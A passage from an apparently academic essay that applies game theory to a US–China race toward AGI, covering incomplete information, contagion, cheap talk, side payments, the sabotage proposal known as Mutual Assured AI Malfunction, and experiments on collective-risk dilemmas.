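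Tan accepts part of this. If reliable monitoring confirmed that a rival would be unable to deploy AGI for a long time, the leader could weigh the danger again and "step off the ledge". The same would be true if the leader could be sure that a rival was able to deploy AGI but preferred not to.

In the revised draft of May 2026, Tan also responds to the RAND model. He writes that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas his own model starts with the race under way and the rival's acceleration as the default. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain why acceleration should be the default. If both governments are worried, each may be racing only because the other is, in which case neither would have a reason to restart after a joint halt. But an unworried government will keep racing whatever the other does, which is what Tan's argument needs to assume about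 the rival.

The central example also fits Tan's thresholds. With V = 1, a government that puts the risk at 5% expects to gain 0.4 by deploying, so it is outside the suicide region. Its rival, which puts the risk at 30%, is well inside it. Only the rival acts against its own assessment of the danger, and it does so because the first government's assessment favors deploying.

The cancellation also assumes that the rival would deploy at the same time, and with the same risk, whether or not the worried state kept up the pressure. In Tan's model, more time for safety research makes AGI safer. Suppose a rival that no longer felt pressured used the extra time to cut the risk from 30% to 15%. Coming second would then be worth −1.35 to the worried state, more than the −2.1 it expects from rushing to be first. This gives it a reason to ease off if its rival is also worried, but an unworried rival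 would see little need for the extra time.

The Lowy Institute states the conclusion more bluntly, saying that in a winner-takes-all game "the rational move is to ignore the risk". It contrasts the AI race with an ordinary market, where nobody would build a product that had a 50% chance of exploding. In the base model with a 50% risk, a state facing a racing rival gets −4.5 from racing and −5.0 from restraint, so it should race. Facing a rival that restrains, it gets −4.0 from racing and 0 from restraint, so ignoring the risk would be an enormous mistake.

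The same mistake affects Tan's prediction about warning shots, which are AI disasters serious enough to frighten governments but not to ruin them. In *The Suicide Region*, the first draft of the paper, Tan (2025) reasons that a warning shot may raise both countries' estimates of the damage from a catastrophe, but that those estimates cancel out, so the race goes on. He expects the race to speed up if each country trusts only its own AI.

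In the mixed game, the prediction depends on which government the disaster frightens. If it raised the worried government's estimate of the risk from 30% to 50%, both would still race. If it raised the unworried government's estimate from 5% to 15%, racing would no longer be that government's dominant strategy, and the two would be in a stag hunt. They might still race out of distrust, but a treaty that both trusted would hold without penalties.

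## The view that not knowing the rival's belief is enough to cause a race

The worried government in the mixed game knew that its rival put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. A real government knows its own estimate but has to guess its rival's. Some arms race theory suggests that this uncertainty alone can start a race, even between two worried governments that would both keep a treaty they trusted.

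Game theorists say that players have incomplete information when at least one of them doesn't know another's payoffs or beliefs. They call a player's private information its type. Here, a government's type is its perceived risk, so a 15% type is a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%. Each government knows its own type and estimates how likely its rival is to be each possible type. It uses that estimate only to predict what its rival will do, not to revise its own view of the danger.

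### How much trust a worried state needs

Suppose a government thinks its rival will restrain with probability q. In the base model, a worried government gains 10p − 1 by restraining if its rival does too, and loses 1 − p by restraining if its rival races. Restraint is the better choice when q(10p − 1) is at least (1 − q)(1 − p), and solving for q gives the required trust:

q* = (1 − p)/(9p)

This is 90% at a perceived risk of 11%, 63% at 15% and 26% at 30%. It falls fastest just above the switch point of 10%, where a few more percentage points of perceived risk make a government much more willing to risk trusting its rival.

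Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use only two types of state. A normal state has the payoffs of a stag hunt, and a "bad" state always chooses the aggressive action, as an unworried state does in the base model. Each side's mistrust is the probability it gives to facing a bad rival. They show that two normal states can both hold back only if neither side's mistrust is above a cut-off, which in the base model is 1 − q*. The cut-off is 37% for a 15% type and 74% for a 30% type, so a 30% type can hold back even if it thinks its rival is probably unworried.

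One side's mistrust is enough to cause a race. Suppose both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 15%. The Chinese government knows that the American government is worried, but the American government thinks there is an even chance that China's is not, so it will race. The Chinese government knows about this mistrust, so it expects the American government to race and races too.

Jervis attributed such spirals partly to states' failure to understand them. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) showed that they can occur without that failure. When a rival builds up its arms, a perfectly rational state may have good reason to fear it more.

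Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that tragic spirals, in which both sides only want security, are probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. The base model supports this conclusion if the worried governments are very worried. Suppose that two governments would each be a 30% type if worried, and that each has the same independent chance of being worried. They have to race only if that chance is below 26%. If the odds are accurate, at most 7% (26% of 26%) of the pairs that have to race contain two worried governments. The rest contain at least one government that would have raced anyway. For 15% types, the ceiling is 40%. If one government is known to be worried and only the other is in doubt, the ceilings rise to 26% for 30% types and 63% for 15% types. In both cases, a tragic race is a more serious possibility between governments that are only moderately afraid.

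Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, also found that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Worried governments in the base model fit that description, because they need less trust to cooperate as the risk they perceive rises. Scholars have long disagreed about how much such signals help. Offensive realists, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe them, think states have to assume the worst about each other. Their opponents think benign states can always find a signal that is costly enough to be credible but not too risky to send.

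### How the least worried types can set off a race

With only two types, a government is either sure to race or clearly afraid. The following example, invented for illustration, also allows levels of perceived risk in between. Each government knows its own perceived risk, but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 30%. Both governments know all this, and both choose at the same time.

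Two thirds of the possible types are above the switch point of 10%, so most governments would keep a treaty they trusted. But types below 10% race whatever they expect, so no government can be more than 67% sure of its rival's restraint. Every type below 14.3% needs to be surer than that, so these types race too. A 12% type, for example, would need to be 81% sure.

Each government can work this out about the other. The highest possible chance of restraint is therefore not 67% but 52%, the share of types above 14.3%. That is too low for the types just above 14.3%, who drop out in turn:

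| Types already certain to race | Highest possible chance that the rival restrains | Types that this chance is too low for |
|---|---|---|
| below 10% | 67% | below 14.3% |
| below 14.3% | 52% | below 17.5% |
| below 17.5% | 42% | below 21.1% |
| below 21.1% | 30% | below 27.1% |
| below 27.1% | 10% | below 53.8% |

No government in this example puts the risk as high as 53.8%, so after five steps every type races. A government at 29% would have held back if it saw a 27% chance that its rival would too, and two thirds of its possible rivals would have kept a treaty they trusted. It races because the 12% types race to guard against the 8% types, the 16% types race to guard against the 12% types, and so on up to its own level. Both governments are worried in 44% of all pairs, and all of those pairs race.

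Algebra gives the same answer faster. If some types did restrain, there would have to be a cut-off c with every type above it restraining and every type below it racing. A government exactly at the cut-off would be indifferent, so the chance of meeting a rival above c would equal its required trust:

1 − c/0.3 = (1 − c)/(9c)

This simplifies to 30c² − 10c + 1 = 0, which has no real solution. A government exactly at the cut-off would rather race, wherever the cut-off is placed.

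Now let the estimates range from 0 to 50%. The equation becomes 18c² − 10c + 1 = 0, and c = 13.1% solves it. Types above 13.1% can all restrain, because they make up 74% of the possible types, and 74% is exactly what the 13.1% type needs. The least worried types still race and still pull a few others with them, but the chain stops after about three points. (A second solution, at 42.5%, is precarious, since slightly more trust would bring in the types below it. A race by every type also remains an equilibrium, as it does in any stag hunt.)

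Small changes in the range make a large difference. If the top of the range is 35%, no type can restrain, but once it reaches 36%, every type above 20% can. Raising the bottom of the range also works. If the estimates run from 6% to 30%, types above 16% can restrain, although three tenths of the worried types (those between 10% and 16%) and every unworried one still race. Raising the bottom helps because each government can rule out a rival that sees almost no danger, even though no one has become more frightened.

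### A small chance of a committed racer

In the 0 to 30% example, a third of the types are committed to racing from the start. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved that a far smaller share can be enough. In their model, two countries decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. A country's type is its private cost of arming, c, which can be political or moral as well as financial. The rest is as follows:

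- If neither country arms, both get 0.
- A country that arms alone gets m − c, where m is the value of being ahead.
- If both arm, each gets −c.
- A country that stays unarmed against an armed rival gets −d.

A country whose cost is below m arms whatever its rival does. All other types are in a stag hunt, because even the highest possible cost is below d. The two countries' costs are independent, so a country learns nothing about its rival's cost from its own.

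The result then depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. For every cost c, the share of types whose cost is at most c, multiplied by d, must be at least c. If this holds, an arms race is certain however small m is, and so however rare the committed types are.

Costs spread evenly over a range always satisfy the condition. Suppose they run from 0 to 1, with d = 1.2 and m = 0.05, so that 5% of types are committed to arming. This makes arming the better choice for the 11% of types with the lowest costs, which in turn makes it better for the lowest 17%, then 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69% and 84%, and finally for everyone.

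An even spread doesn't always end this way in the base model, as the 0 to 50% example showed. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, required trust falls steadily as a country's cost rises, and it always stays above the share of types that could still restrain. In the base model, required trust drops from 100% to 63% as perceived risk rises from 10% to 15%, so the chain can break.

The result also requires substantial uncertainty about the rival's cost. If each country is nearly sure that its rival's cost is close to some known figure well above m, the multiplier condition fails and restraint remains possible. The condition also fails if low-cost types are rare enough, because a country of moderate cost is then unlikely to face one. Kydd's 1997 model has only greedy states and security seekers, so if greedy states are rare enough, the security seekers have no reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström reach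 a different result because they allow for every type in between.

### Governments that see almost the same danger

American and Chinese officials can read much of the same research, so their estimates may not be independent. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied closely related types in a 1993 paper on what economists now call global games. As Baliga and Sjöström describe it, each player observes the true payoffs with some noise. When the noise is small, each chooses the risk-dominant action, which in a symmetric game is the one it would prefer if its rival were equally likely to choose either action.

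In the base model, restraint is risk dominant when required trust is below 50%, which happens when perceived risk is above 18.2%. The switch point is only 10%. Two governments that both put the risk at 15% would therefore each keep a treaty if they trusted the other to keep it. By this reasoning, they would race anyway, even if each were almost certain that the other's estimate was within a percentage point of its own.

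To see why, suppose that each government's estimate is the true risk plus a small error, and that each restrains if its estimate is above some cut-off. A government whose estimate falls exactly on the cut-off thinks its rival is as likely to restrain as to race. If the cut-off were 15%, that government would need a 63% chance that its rival would restrain, so it would race. The cut-off therefore has to rise to 18.2%, where an even chance is just enough. The size of the errors doesn't matter, provided that a true risk below 10% seemed possible to begin with.

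A government that dreads defeat must see a much higher risk of AI catastrophe before it will hold back. If losing were as bad as catastrophe, with a payoff of −9, the threshold would be a 40% risk.

Above the threshold, restraint is possible in the base model but not guaranteed. Carlsson and van Damme's full result requires some levels of risk at which a state would show restraint even if its rival raced, and the base model has no such levels short of certain catastrophe.

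Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, from 1989, is about doubts over what the other side knows. In a version with the base model's payoffs, both governments put the risk at 15% and need 63% trust. China's estimate is common knowledge, but the United States was equally likely to have put the risk at 5%. If the American estimate is 15%, an American computer sends China a message saying so. China's computer automatically confirms receipt, the American computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost.

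If China receives nothing, it is 99% sure that the United States is unworried, so it races. A worried American government that has sent its message and heard nothing back knows that either the message or China's confirmation was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because the confirmation could be lost only if the message arrived. So the United States thinks there is a slightly more than 50% chance that China received nothing and will race. It needs 63% trust to hold back and has less than 50%, so it races too.

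China is in the same position if its first confirmation goes unanswered, and so is each side at every later stage. After twenty confirmations, both governments know that both are worried, and each knows that the other knows it, but neither shows restraint. Two 30% types would each need only 26% trust, so a single message that arrives would be enough for them to show restraint.

Leaders do not negotiate by automatic e-mail, and two who make their statements in the same room know at once that each has heard the other. Public evidence can help in a similar way. Baliga and Sjöström cite later research on global games in which a sufficiently precise public signal makes both outcomes possible again. A risk assessment that both governments had publicly received might therefore encourage restraint more than two private assessments that reached the same figure.

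### Whether talking helps

A state may not believe what its rival says. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody, and Baliga and Sjöström put arms control treaties without an enforcer in this category. Every type of state, including those that intend to arm, wants its rival to stay unarmed. All of them therefore seem to have a reason to send the same peaceful message, and the listener would learn nothing from it.

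Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which talk works. Countries fall into three groups by their cost of arming. "Very tough" types have the lowest costs, "fairly tough" types have slightly higher costs, and "normal" types, the large majority, have the highest. Before choosing whether to arm, normal and very tough types say "Dove" and fairly tough types say "Hawk."

| Who meets whom | What they say | What follows |
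|---|---|---|
| Two normal types | Dove, Dove | Neither arms |
| Two fairly tough types | Hawk, Hawk | Neither arms |
| A normal and a very tough type | Dove, Dove | Only the very tough type arms |
| Two very tough types | Dove, Dove | Both arm |
| A fairly tough type and any other | Hawk, Dove | Both arm |

A very tough type says Dove because it hopes to arm against a trusting rival. A fairly tough type cares most about matching its rival's choice, so it says Hawk, giving up some chances of peace to be certain what the rival will do. A normal type that hears Dove therefore knows that its rival is either normal or very tough. This rules out the types in between, which carried the contagion upward. If very tough types are rare enough, the normal type takes the risk of not arming, and the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero.

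Some normal types get cheated. Baliga and Sjöström show that this is unavoidable, because a committed type would never reveal itself if that made its rival arm. They give Hitler as an example of an insincere dove, because in 1935 he agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British in a treaty he didn't intend to respect. Churchill was a sincere dove when he proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany responded as a hawk.

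The result depends on few governments being committed to racing whatever they hear. With the base model's payoffs and risk estimates spread evenly from 0 to 30%, a third of governments would be committed in this way, and no cutoffs between the three groups satisfy all the conditions. Talk could do more to prevent a race if almost every government were worried about the risk but none could be quite sure that its rival was. Even then, there is also an equilibrium in which everybody ignores the messages.

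### Whether knowing one side's belief, or moving first, helps

Baliga and Sjöström point out that no contagion can occur if one country's type is common knowledge. Suppose that estimates still range from 0 to 30%, but everyone knows that the United States' estimate is 30%. China no longer has to wonder how the United States will respond to Chinese doubts, so it can hold back if its estimate is above 10%. There is then a 67% chance that China will hold back, and the United States needs only a 26% chance to do the same. Both can hold back, although neither could when both estimates were private.

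However, making an estimate known can prevent a race only if the estimate is high enough. If everyone knew that the United States put the risk of catastrophe at 12%, it would need to be 81% sure that China would not race, and both would race. Whether a government can make its estimate known is a separate problem.

Letting one government move first can also stop the unravelling. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare states that choose at the same time with states that choose in turn, where the second sees what the first has done. If the second state rarely misreads restraint as aggression, peace is easier to sustain when the states choose in turn.

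In the 0 to 30% example, both sides restrain in 55% of cases when one moves first and the other sees its choice, compared with none when they choose at the same time. In another 27%, the first mover restrains and its rival races. The second mover will race if its rival has raced, but if its rival has restrained, it will do the same as long as its own estimate of the risk is above 10%. Racing first therefore leads to a mutual race, while restraining first has a two-thirds chance of leading to mutual restraint. That chance is enough for any government that puts the risk above 5.3% to restrain first.

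Moving first only helps if the second mover can recognise restraint. If two governments that are 15% types when worried choose at the same time, each needs 63% trust. A government that moves first needs only 39% if its rival reads it correctly. This advantage shrinks as misreadings become more common, and disappears once the rival would mistake restraint for racing 39% of the time. A closed data centre is fairly easy to recognise, but restraint may be harder to read when a government halts its most advanced training runs and keeps using existing systems.

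Misreadings do more damage when they are private. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study a repeated game in which the states take turns going first and each cares only about the current round. If both sides learn of every misreading, two normal states eventually recognise each other as normal and settle into peace. If a state doesn't know that its rival has misread it, the two can become trapped in conflict permanently. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore dispute Kydd's claim that tragic conflicts are rare. In their model, such conflicts can remain fairly likely even as the chance of any one misreading approaches zero. A race to AGI might not last long enough for two normal states to recognise each other in this way.

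### What models of AI races leave out

The theory so far is about arms in general. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) apply incomplete information to races for dangerous technologies such as advanced AI. But any uncertainty in their model is about how capable a rival is. Each state divides its effort between safety and performance. Better performance makes a state more likely to win, and the more effort the winner has put into safety, the less likely a disaster is. A disaster is equally bad for both states.

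They find that when capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut back on safety to win. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge, except when even a small lead is nearly certain to bring victory.

Their historical example is the Manhattan Project. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the American government to delay while physicists did more calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that development took priority over safety partly because the Americans were uncertain about Germany's progress. That uncertainty was about how far the Germans had got, rather than how dangerous they thought the bomb was.

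In their model both states also understand the danger in the same way, so there are no unworried types to start a contagion. The more recent *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly gives both states the same loss from a catastrophe and the same 15% risk from racing, but lets them differ in capability. Under some conditions both states would prefer a pause but each fears that the other will race, and the outcome then depends on diplomatic trust. The model has no private beliefs from which to derive the level of trust.

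The distinction matters for what governments should disclose. Two states that reveal their capabilities may discover that they are evenly matched and race harder. Revealing beliefs about the danger has no such drawback in the invented examples. When estimates range from 0 to 50% and are private, both governments restrain in 55% of pairs in the best equilibrium. If both estimates were public, mutual restraint would be possible whenever both governments are worried, which is 64% of pairs. For estimates from 0 to 30%, making them public would raise the figure from zero to 44%.

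## What a worried state can do when its rival is not worried

A worried state could try to change its rival's mind with evidence about the danger. Without changing the rival's mind, it can hold back alone, try to win the race and be careful with what it builds, pay its rival to hold back, or threaten to wreck its rival's project.

The first option always fails in the base model, because a state does better by racing if its rival is racing. This result depends on the assumption that a state that holds back has no chance of winning, and a different assumption can reverse it.

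### Restraint alone

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, models a race that a state can win without racing. Each of two states either races or pauses. A state that pauses is still in the running, but it takes every precaution, so its system is safe if it comes first. A state that races goes faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. Four variables describe the rest:

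- Δ, the capability gap, is the stronger state's lead in such things as computing power, research and wealth.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of catastrophe, in multiples of the value of a safe win.
- σ, technological uncertainty, determines how much a lead or a burst of speed counts. When σ is small, a slight advantage almost settles the race.

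If both states choose the same policy, the stronger one wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when neither is ahead. If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state's odds of winning are multiplied by e^(0.15/σ). When σ = 0.1, this factor is about 4.5, so if the two are equally strong, the state that races wins 82% of the time and the state that pauses wins 18%.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and the rival holds back. Racing raises a state's chance of a safe win from 50% to 69.5% but creates a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. The extra 19.5 points are worth that risk only if C is below about 1.6.

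Now suppose the rival races. If the state restrains itself, its chance of a safe win falls from 42.5% to 18.2%. The chance of catastrophe also falls, from 15% to 12.3%, because the careful side now sometimes finishes first. Giving up 24.3 percentage points of safe victory to remove 2.74 points of catastrophe risk is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

A state therefore races whatever its rival does when C is below 1.6, restrains if its rival does when C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and restrains even if its rival races when C is above 8.9. Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they are in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both restrain. In Subversion, the stronger state restrains and the weaker one races, which can happen even when both fear catastrophe equally. For example, if the stronger state would win an even race 90% of the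 time, it restrains even if its rival races once C passes 1.0, while the weaker state keeps racing until C reaches 3.7.

The paper gives both states the same C and leaves differing beliefs to future work. But each state's thresholds depend only on its own C, so the two can have different values:

| Outcome for the state | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
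| It races alone | 0.572 | 0.082 | −0.531 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.325 | −1.075 |
| It restrains alone | 0.060 | −0.431 | −1.044 |

A state with C = 1 races whatever its rival does. If the other state puts C at 5, it races too, because its payoff is −0.325 from racing and −0.431 from restraining itself alone. If it puts C at 10, it restrains itself even though its rival races.

The rival's greater fear alone raises the calmer state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% and more than doubles its payoff, from 0.275 to 0.572. The frightened state has made the world slightly safer by its own estimate, but it has also made it likely that the government taking the danger less seriously will win.

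The base model never produces this result because a second racer adds no danger in it, so a state cannot reduce the danger by dropping out. The base model is an extreme case of this model. On the same payoff scale, victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −4, and the only remaining difference is that a state that restrains never wins in the base model.

Giving that state back its 18% chance changes the central example. Suppose both governments accept these stakes and agree about how much faster racing would make them, but disagree about how likely a racing winner is to cause catastrophe. A government would then hold back alone if it put that risk above about 26%. The worried government puts it at 30%, so it would hold back even though its rival, which puts it at 5%, would keep racing.

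How much fear this takes depends heavily on W and σ. The first three rows below use settings that Roussel and colleagues map, and the last is added for comparison. All four rows assume the two states have equal capability.

| W | σ | Chance of winning if it restrains alone | Restrains if its rival does, for C above | Restrains even alone, for C above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 18% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
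| 0.7 | 0.1 | 18% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 32% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 2.2 | 53 |

Nobody knows the right value of σ, and lowering it from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the threshold for lone restraint from 2.2 to 53. A government could be very frightened and still race because it thought precautions would slow it down too much.

### Racing to be the careful winner

A worried state might instead decide that winning is the safest outcome. The American government in Katzke and Futerman's example reasons this way when it accepts a 10% risk of losing control to avoid a 20% chance of a Chinese project. The 20% is the chance that China builds a system at all, and the example includes no claim that the American system would be safer. The comparison works only because the government treats a Chinese victory as just as bad as losing control.

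Some people rank the outcomes differently. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to be enslaved by the Nazis than to risk ending mankind with the first atomic test.

Suppose the American government values defeat at −1 and catastrophe at −9, as in the base model, and values victory only as a way to avoid both. Building a system that carries a 10% risk of catastrophe has an expected payoff of −0.9. If the government stops, there is a 20% chance that China builds a system. If that system would also carry a 10% risk, the expected payoff of stopping is −0.36, so the government should stop. It should build only if it thinks a Chinese system would escape control more than 44% of the time. The case for building then depends on American engineers being more careful than Chinese ones, which requires the same faith in one's own side as Tan's "saviour's trap".

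The example also assumes that the 20% stays fixed whatever the United States does. If China were worried too, an American halt might lower the figure, and a treaty might lower it further. But an unworried rival will build whether or not the other state stops, so 20% would be far too low. If the rival is certain to build, the expected loss is 1.8 from stopping and 0.9 from building, even with the same 10% risk on both sides. The case for building is therefore strongest against an unworried rival.

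This strategy still requires the worried state to finish first without increasing the 10% risk. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a careful state wins only 18% of the time against an equally capable rival that races. But a state with a lead big enough to win 90% of the time when both sides take the same precautions still wins 67% of the time when it takes full precautions, and the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to 5%.

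Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case in 2024, arguing that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down at the critical moment and spend extra time on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and colleagues, lists this plan's assumptions. China would have to let the United States finish without going to war, and the United States would then have to intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses. Washington would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

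The lead that lets a worried state be careful also makes its rival harder to bring into a treaty. If the two states are level, each will hold back alongside the other once C passes 1.6. A laggard whose rival has a 90% chance of winning will do so only once C passes 3.7, because cutting corners is its main hope of catching up. If the worried state is the laggard, it has hardly any room to be careful, and would hold back alone only if it put C above 16.8.

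### Paying the rival to hold back

The worried state can pay its rival to restrain, even if the rival isn't afraid, as long as it offers something the rival wants. In the base model, if the worried state restrains, an unworried rival gains 1 − 10p by racing, where p is the risk the rival perceives. A payment larger than that makes restraint the rival's better choice. The payment must exceed 0.5 if the rival puts the risk at 5%, 0.8 if it puts the risk at 2%, and 1, the full value of victory, if it sees no risk at all.

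The worried state can do this and still come out ahead. At a perceived risk of 30%, it expects a payoff of −2.7 from a mutual race and 0 from mutual restraint, so it would give up anything worth less than 2.7 to secure mutual restraint. No one can really compare two governments' gains on a single scale, but the gap is wide enough to leave room for a deal. A more fearful rival would accept a smaller concession, so the rival has a reason to look less worried than it is.

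The rival could also take the money and race in secret. Suppose the worried state withholds the whole payment and starts racing if it detects this in time. The payment then makes detection much easier to rely on:

| Unworried state's perceived risk | Chance of timely detection needed with no payment | With a payment worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 26% |
| 2% | 82% | 40% |
| 1% | 91% | 45% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

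A government that sees no danger is indifferent between mutual restraint and a mutual race, so threatening to race does not deter it. The worried state could instead offer to pay it for restraint and threaten to withhold the payment if it races.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change their payoffs when survival is at stake. This objection is weak if the unworried government trusts its rival's restraint, because it then gives up only a chance of victory by holding back. The objection is much stronger if that government distrusts its rival and dreads defeat. Suppose it puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, considers defeat as bad as catastrophe, and sees a 50% chance that the worried state is racing in secret. The compensation it would need for restraint then rises from 0.5 to about 2.6, nearly the most the worried state would offer.

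The kind of incentive matters too. Advanced chips are an obvious incentive for the United States to offer China, but they would also help China develop AI faster if it broke the agreement.

The two states could agree to share the winnings instead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, this would lower W. If the loser could count on 30% of what a safe win is worth, a state would switch from racing whatever its rival does to restraining alongside a rival at C = 0.8 instead of 1.6. The government with C = 1 would then be in a stag hunt, even though its view of the danger had not changed. A government with C = 0.5 would still race. The promise is also hard to trust, because a state whose AI had made it dominant could keep everything, and the loser could not force it to share.

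### Threatening to wreck the rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect threats to restrain a rival when promises do not. They think a voluntary moratorium is hopeless because armies want the same dangerous capabilities that are supposed to trigger it. Without coordination, they write, a state's decision to fully automate AI research depends on how likely it thinks a loss of control is. They want the decision to depend on its rivals' fears as well.

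Their proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state that sees a rival making a bid for superintelligence sabotages the project, and the expectation of sabotage keeps anyone from trying. The attacks get more serious in steps:

- Spies find out what the project is doing.
- Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the model, its training data or its chips, so that training goes badly.
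- Open cyberattacks disable the cooling systems of data centres or nearby power plants.
- Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
- The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to attack a rival's AI project however likely it thinks a loss of control is. A rival that loses control puts everyone's survival in doubt, and one that keeps control may be able to dominate everyone else. They conclude that a project will be attacked if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". With effective sabotage, the outcome would depend on the higher of the two states' risk estimates, instead of the lower one as in the base model.

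The threat of sabotage can deter a state that doesn't fear AI, as long as it fears the attack. Suppose it would lose 0.5, in wasted money and damage, if its project were wrecked. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% would give up racing alone if it thought sabotage had more than a 50% chance of succeeding. The threshold is 64% for a government that puts the risk at 1%, and 67% for one that sees no danger. The threat of joining the race can't deter that last government at all.

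Suppose an attack were sure to succeed but might start a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. The worried state's expected loss would be 9p if it joined the race and 9 times the chance of war if it attacked, so it should carry out its threat if the chance of war is lower than p, the risk of catastrophe it perceives. A state that perceives a 30% risk can therefore accept a much higher chance of war than one that perceives a 12% risk. At 12%, its rival, which doesn't share its fear, may also not believe that it would risk such a war over something so unlikely.

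Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States, both of which have nuclear weapons, going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. Officials with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues accept that a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AI improving itself very rapidly. By then there might be little time left for a threat to work.

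*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Of these targets, only North Korea has ever had nuclear weapons, and it has far fewer than China or the United States. The report also says that a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it.

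The second condition may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if states protect their projects well against hackers and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks will remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that cyberattacks are preferable to missile attacks, and want states to get better at cyberattacks. They think hiding from missiles is impractical, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They also want states to agree formally not to build such data centres. An unworried state might sign an agreement if it feared sabotage of its ordinary data centres, but it would give up the protection that makes a race possible.

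Secrecy also makes deterrence harder. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend attacks that leave few traces, and point out that training often goes wrong by itself, which gives saboteurs cover. But they also say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. A government that blames a failed training run on faulty software will fix the software and try again. The delay may be all that the worried state wanted, but it does not deter the government. If the government does discover the sabotage, it will probably conclude that a rival is trying to keep it from winning rather than to prevent a catastrophe, because it thinks its project is 95% safe.

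## Whether people restrain themselves as feared risk rises: the experiments

All of these models assume that a state that trusts its rival will stop racing if the danger looks great enough. Experimenters have tested the same idea on volunteers, usually playing for small sums of money, by telling different groups different probabilities of disaster.

### Paying to avert a shared loss

The best-known test is about climate change. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, each person could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 each, everyone kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing the rest of their money, depending on the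 version of the game.

If all six pay their share, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each has €40 at risk, worth €36 on average when the chance of loss is 10%, €20 when it is 50%, and €4 when it is 90%. The players are therefore in deadlock at 10%, where they gain nothing by reaching the target, and in a stag hunt at 90%. The game switches from one to the other at 50%, where both outcomes are worth €20 on average.

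People responded to the risk, but less than these payoffs would suggest. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that used the same game, reports that only about half the groups reached the target even when the risk was 90%, and that groups facing lower risks did worse.

The groups that failed at 90% all knew the odds, so disagreement about the danger can't explain their failure, but distrust might. Suppose each player chooses once between paying €20 and paying nothing. At 90%, a player should pay if there is at least an 11% chance that all five others will. If the five decide independently, each must be about 64% likely to pay for that chance to reach 11%. A stag hunt should be easier for two states than for six volunteers, because each state depends on only one other.

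### When nobody knows where disaster begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied what happens when players are uncertain. They found that fear of crossing a known threshold can turn climate negotiations from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game (one with several equilibria, such as a stag hunt), and that this made collective action "virtually assured". Uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made little difference, but when players didn't know where the threshold lay, the game turned back into a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation collapsed.

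An invented example shows why the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Six players must together pay enough to reach a threshold, and each loses €30 if they fall short:

- If everyone knows the threshold is €120, and each is due to pay €20, a player who holds back €2 saves €2 and brings on a certain loss of €30. Nobody holds back.
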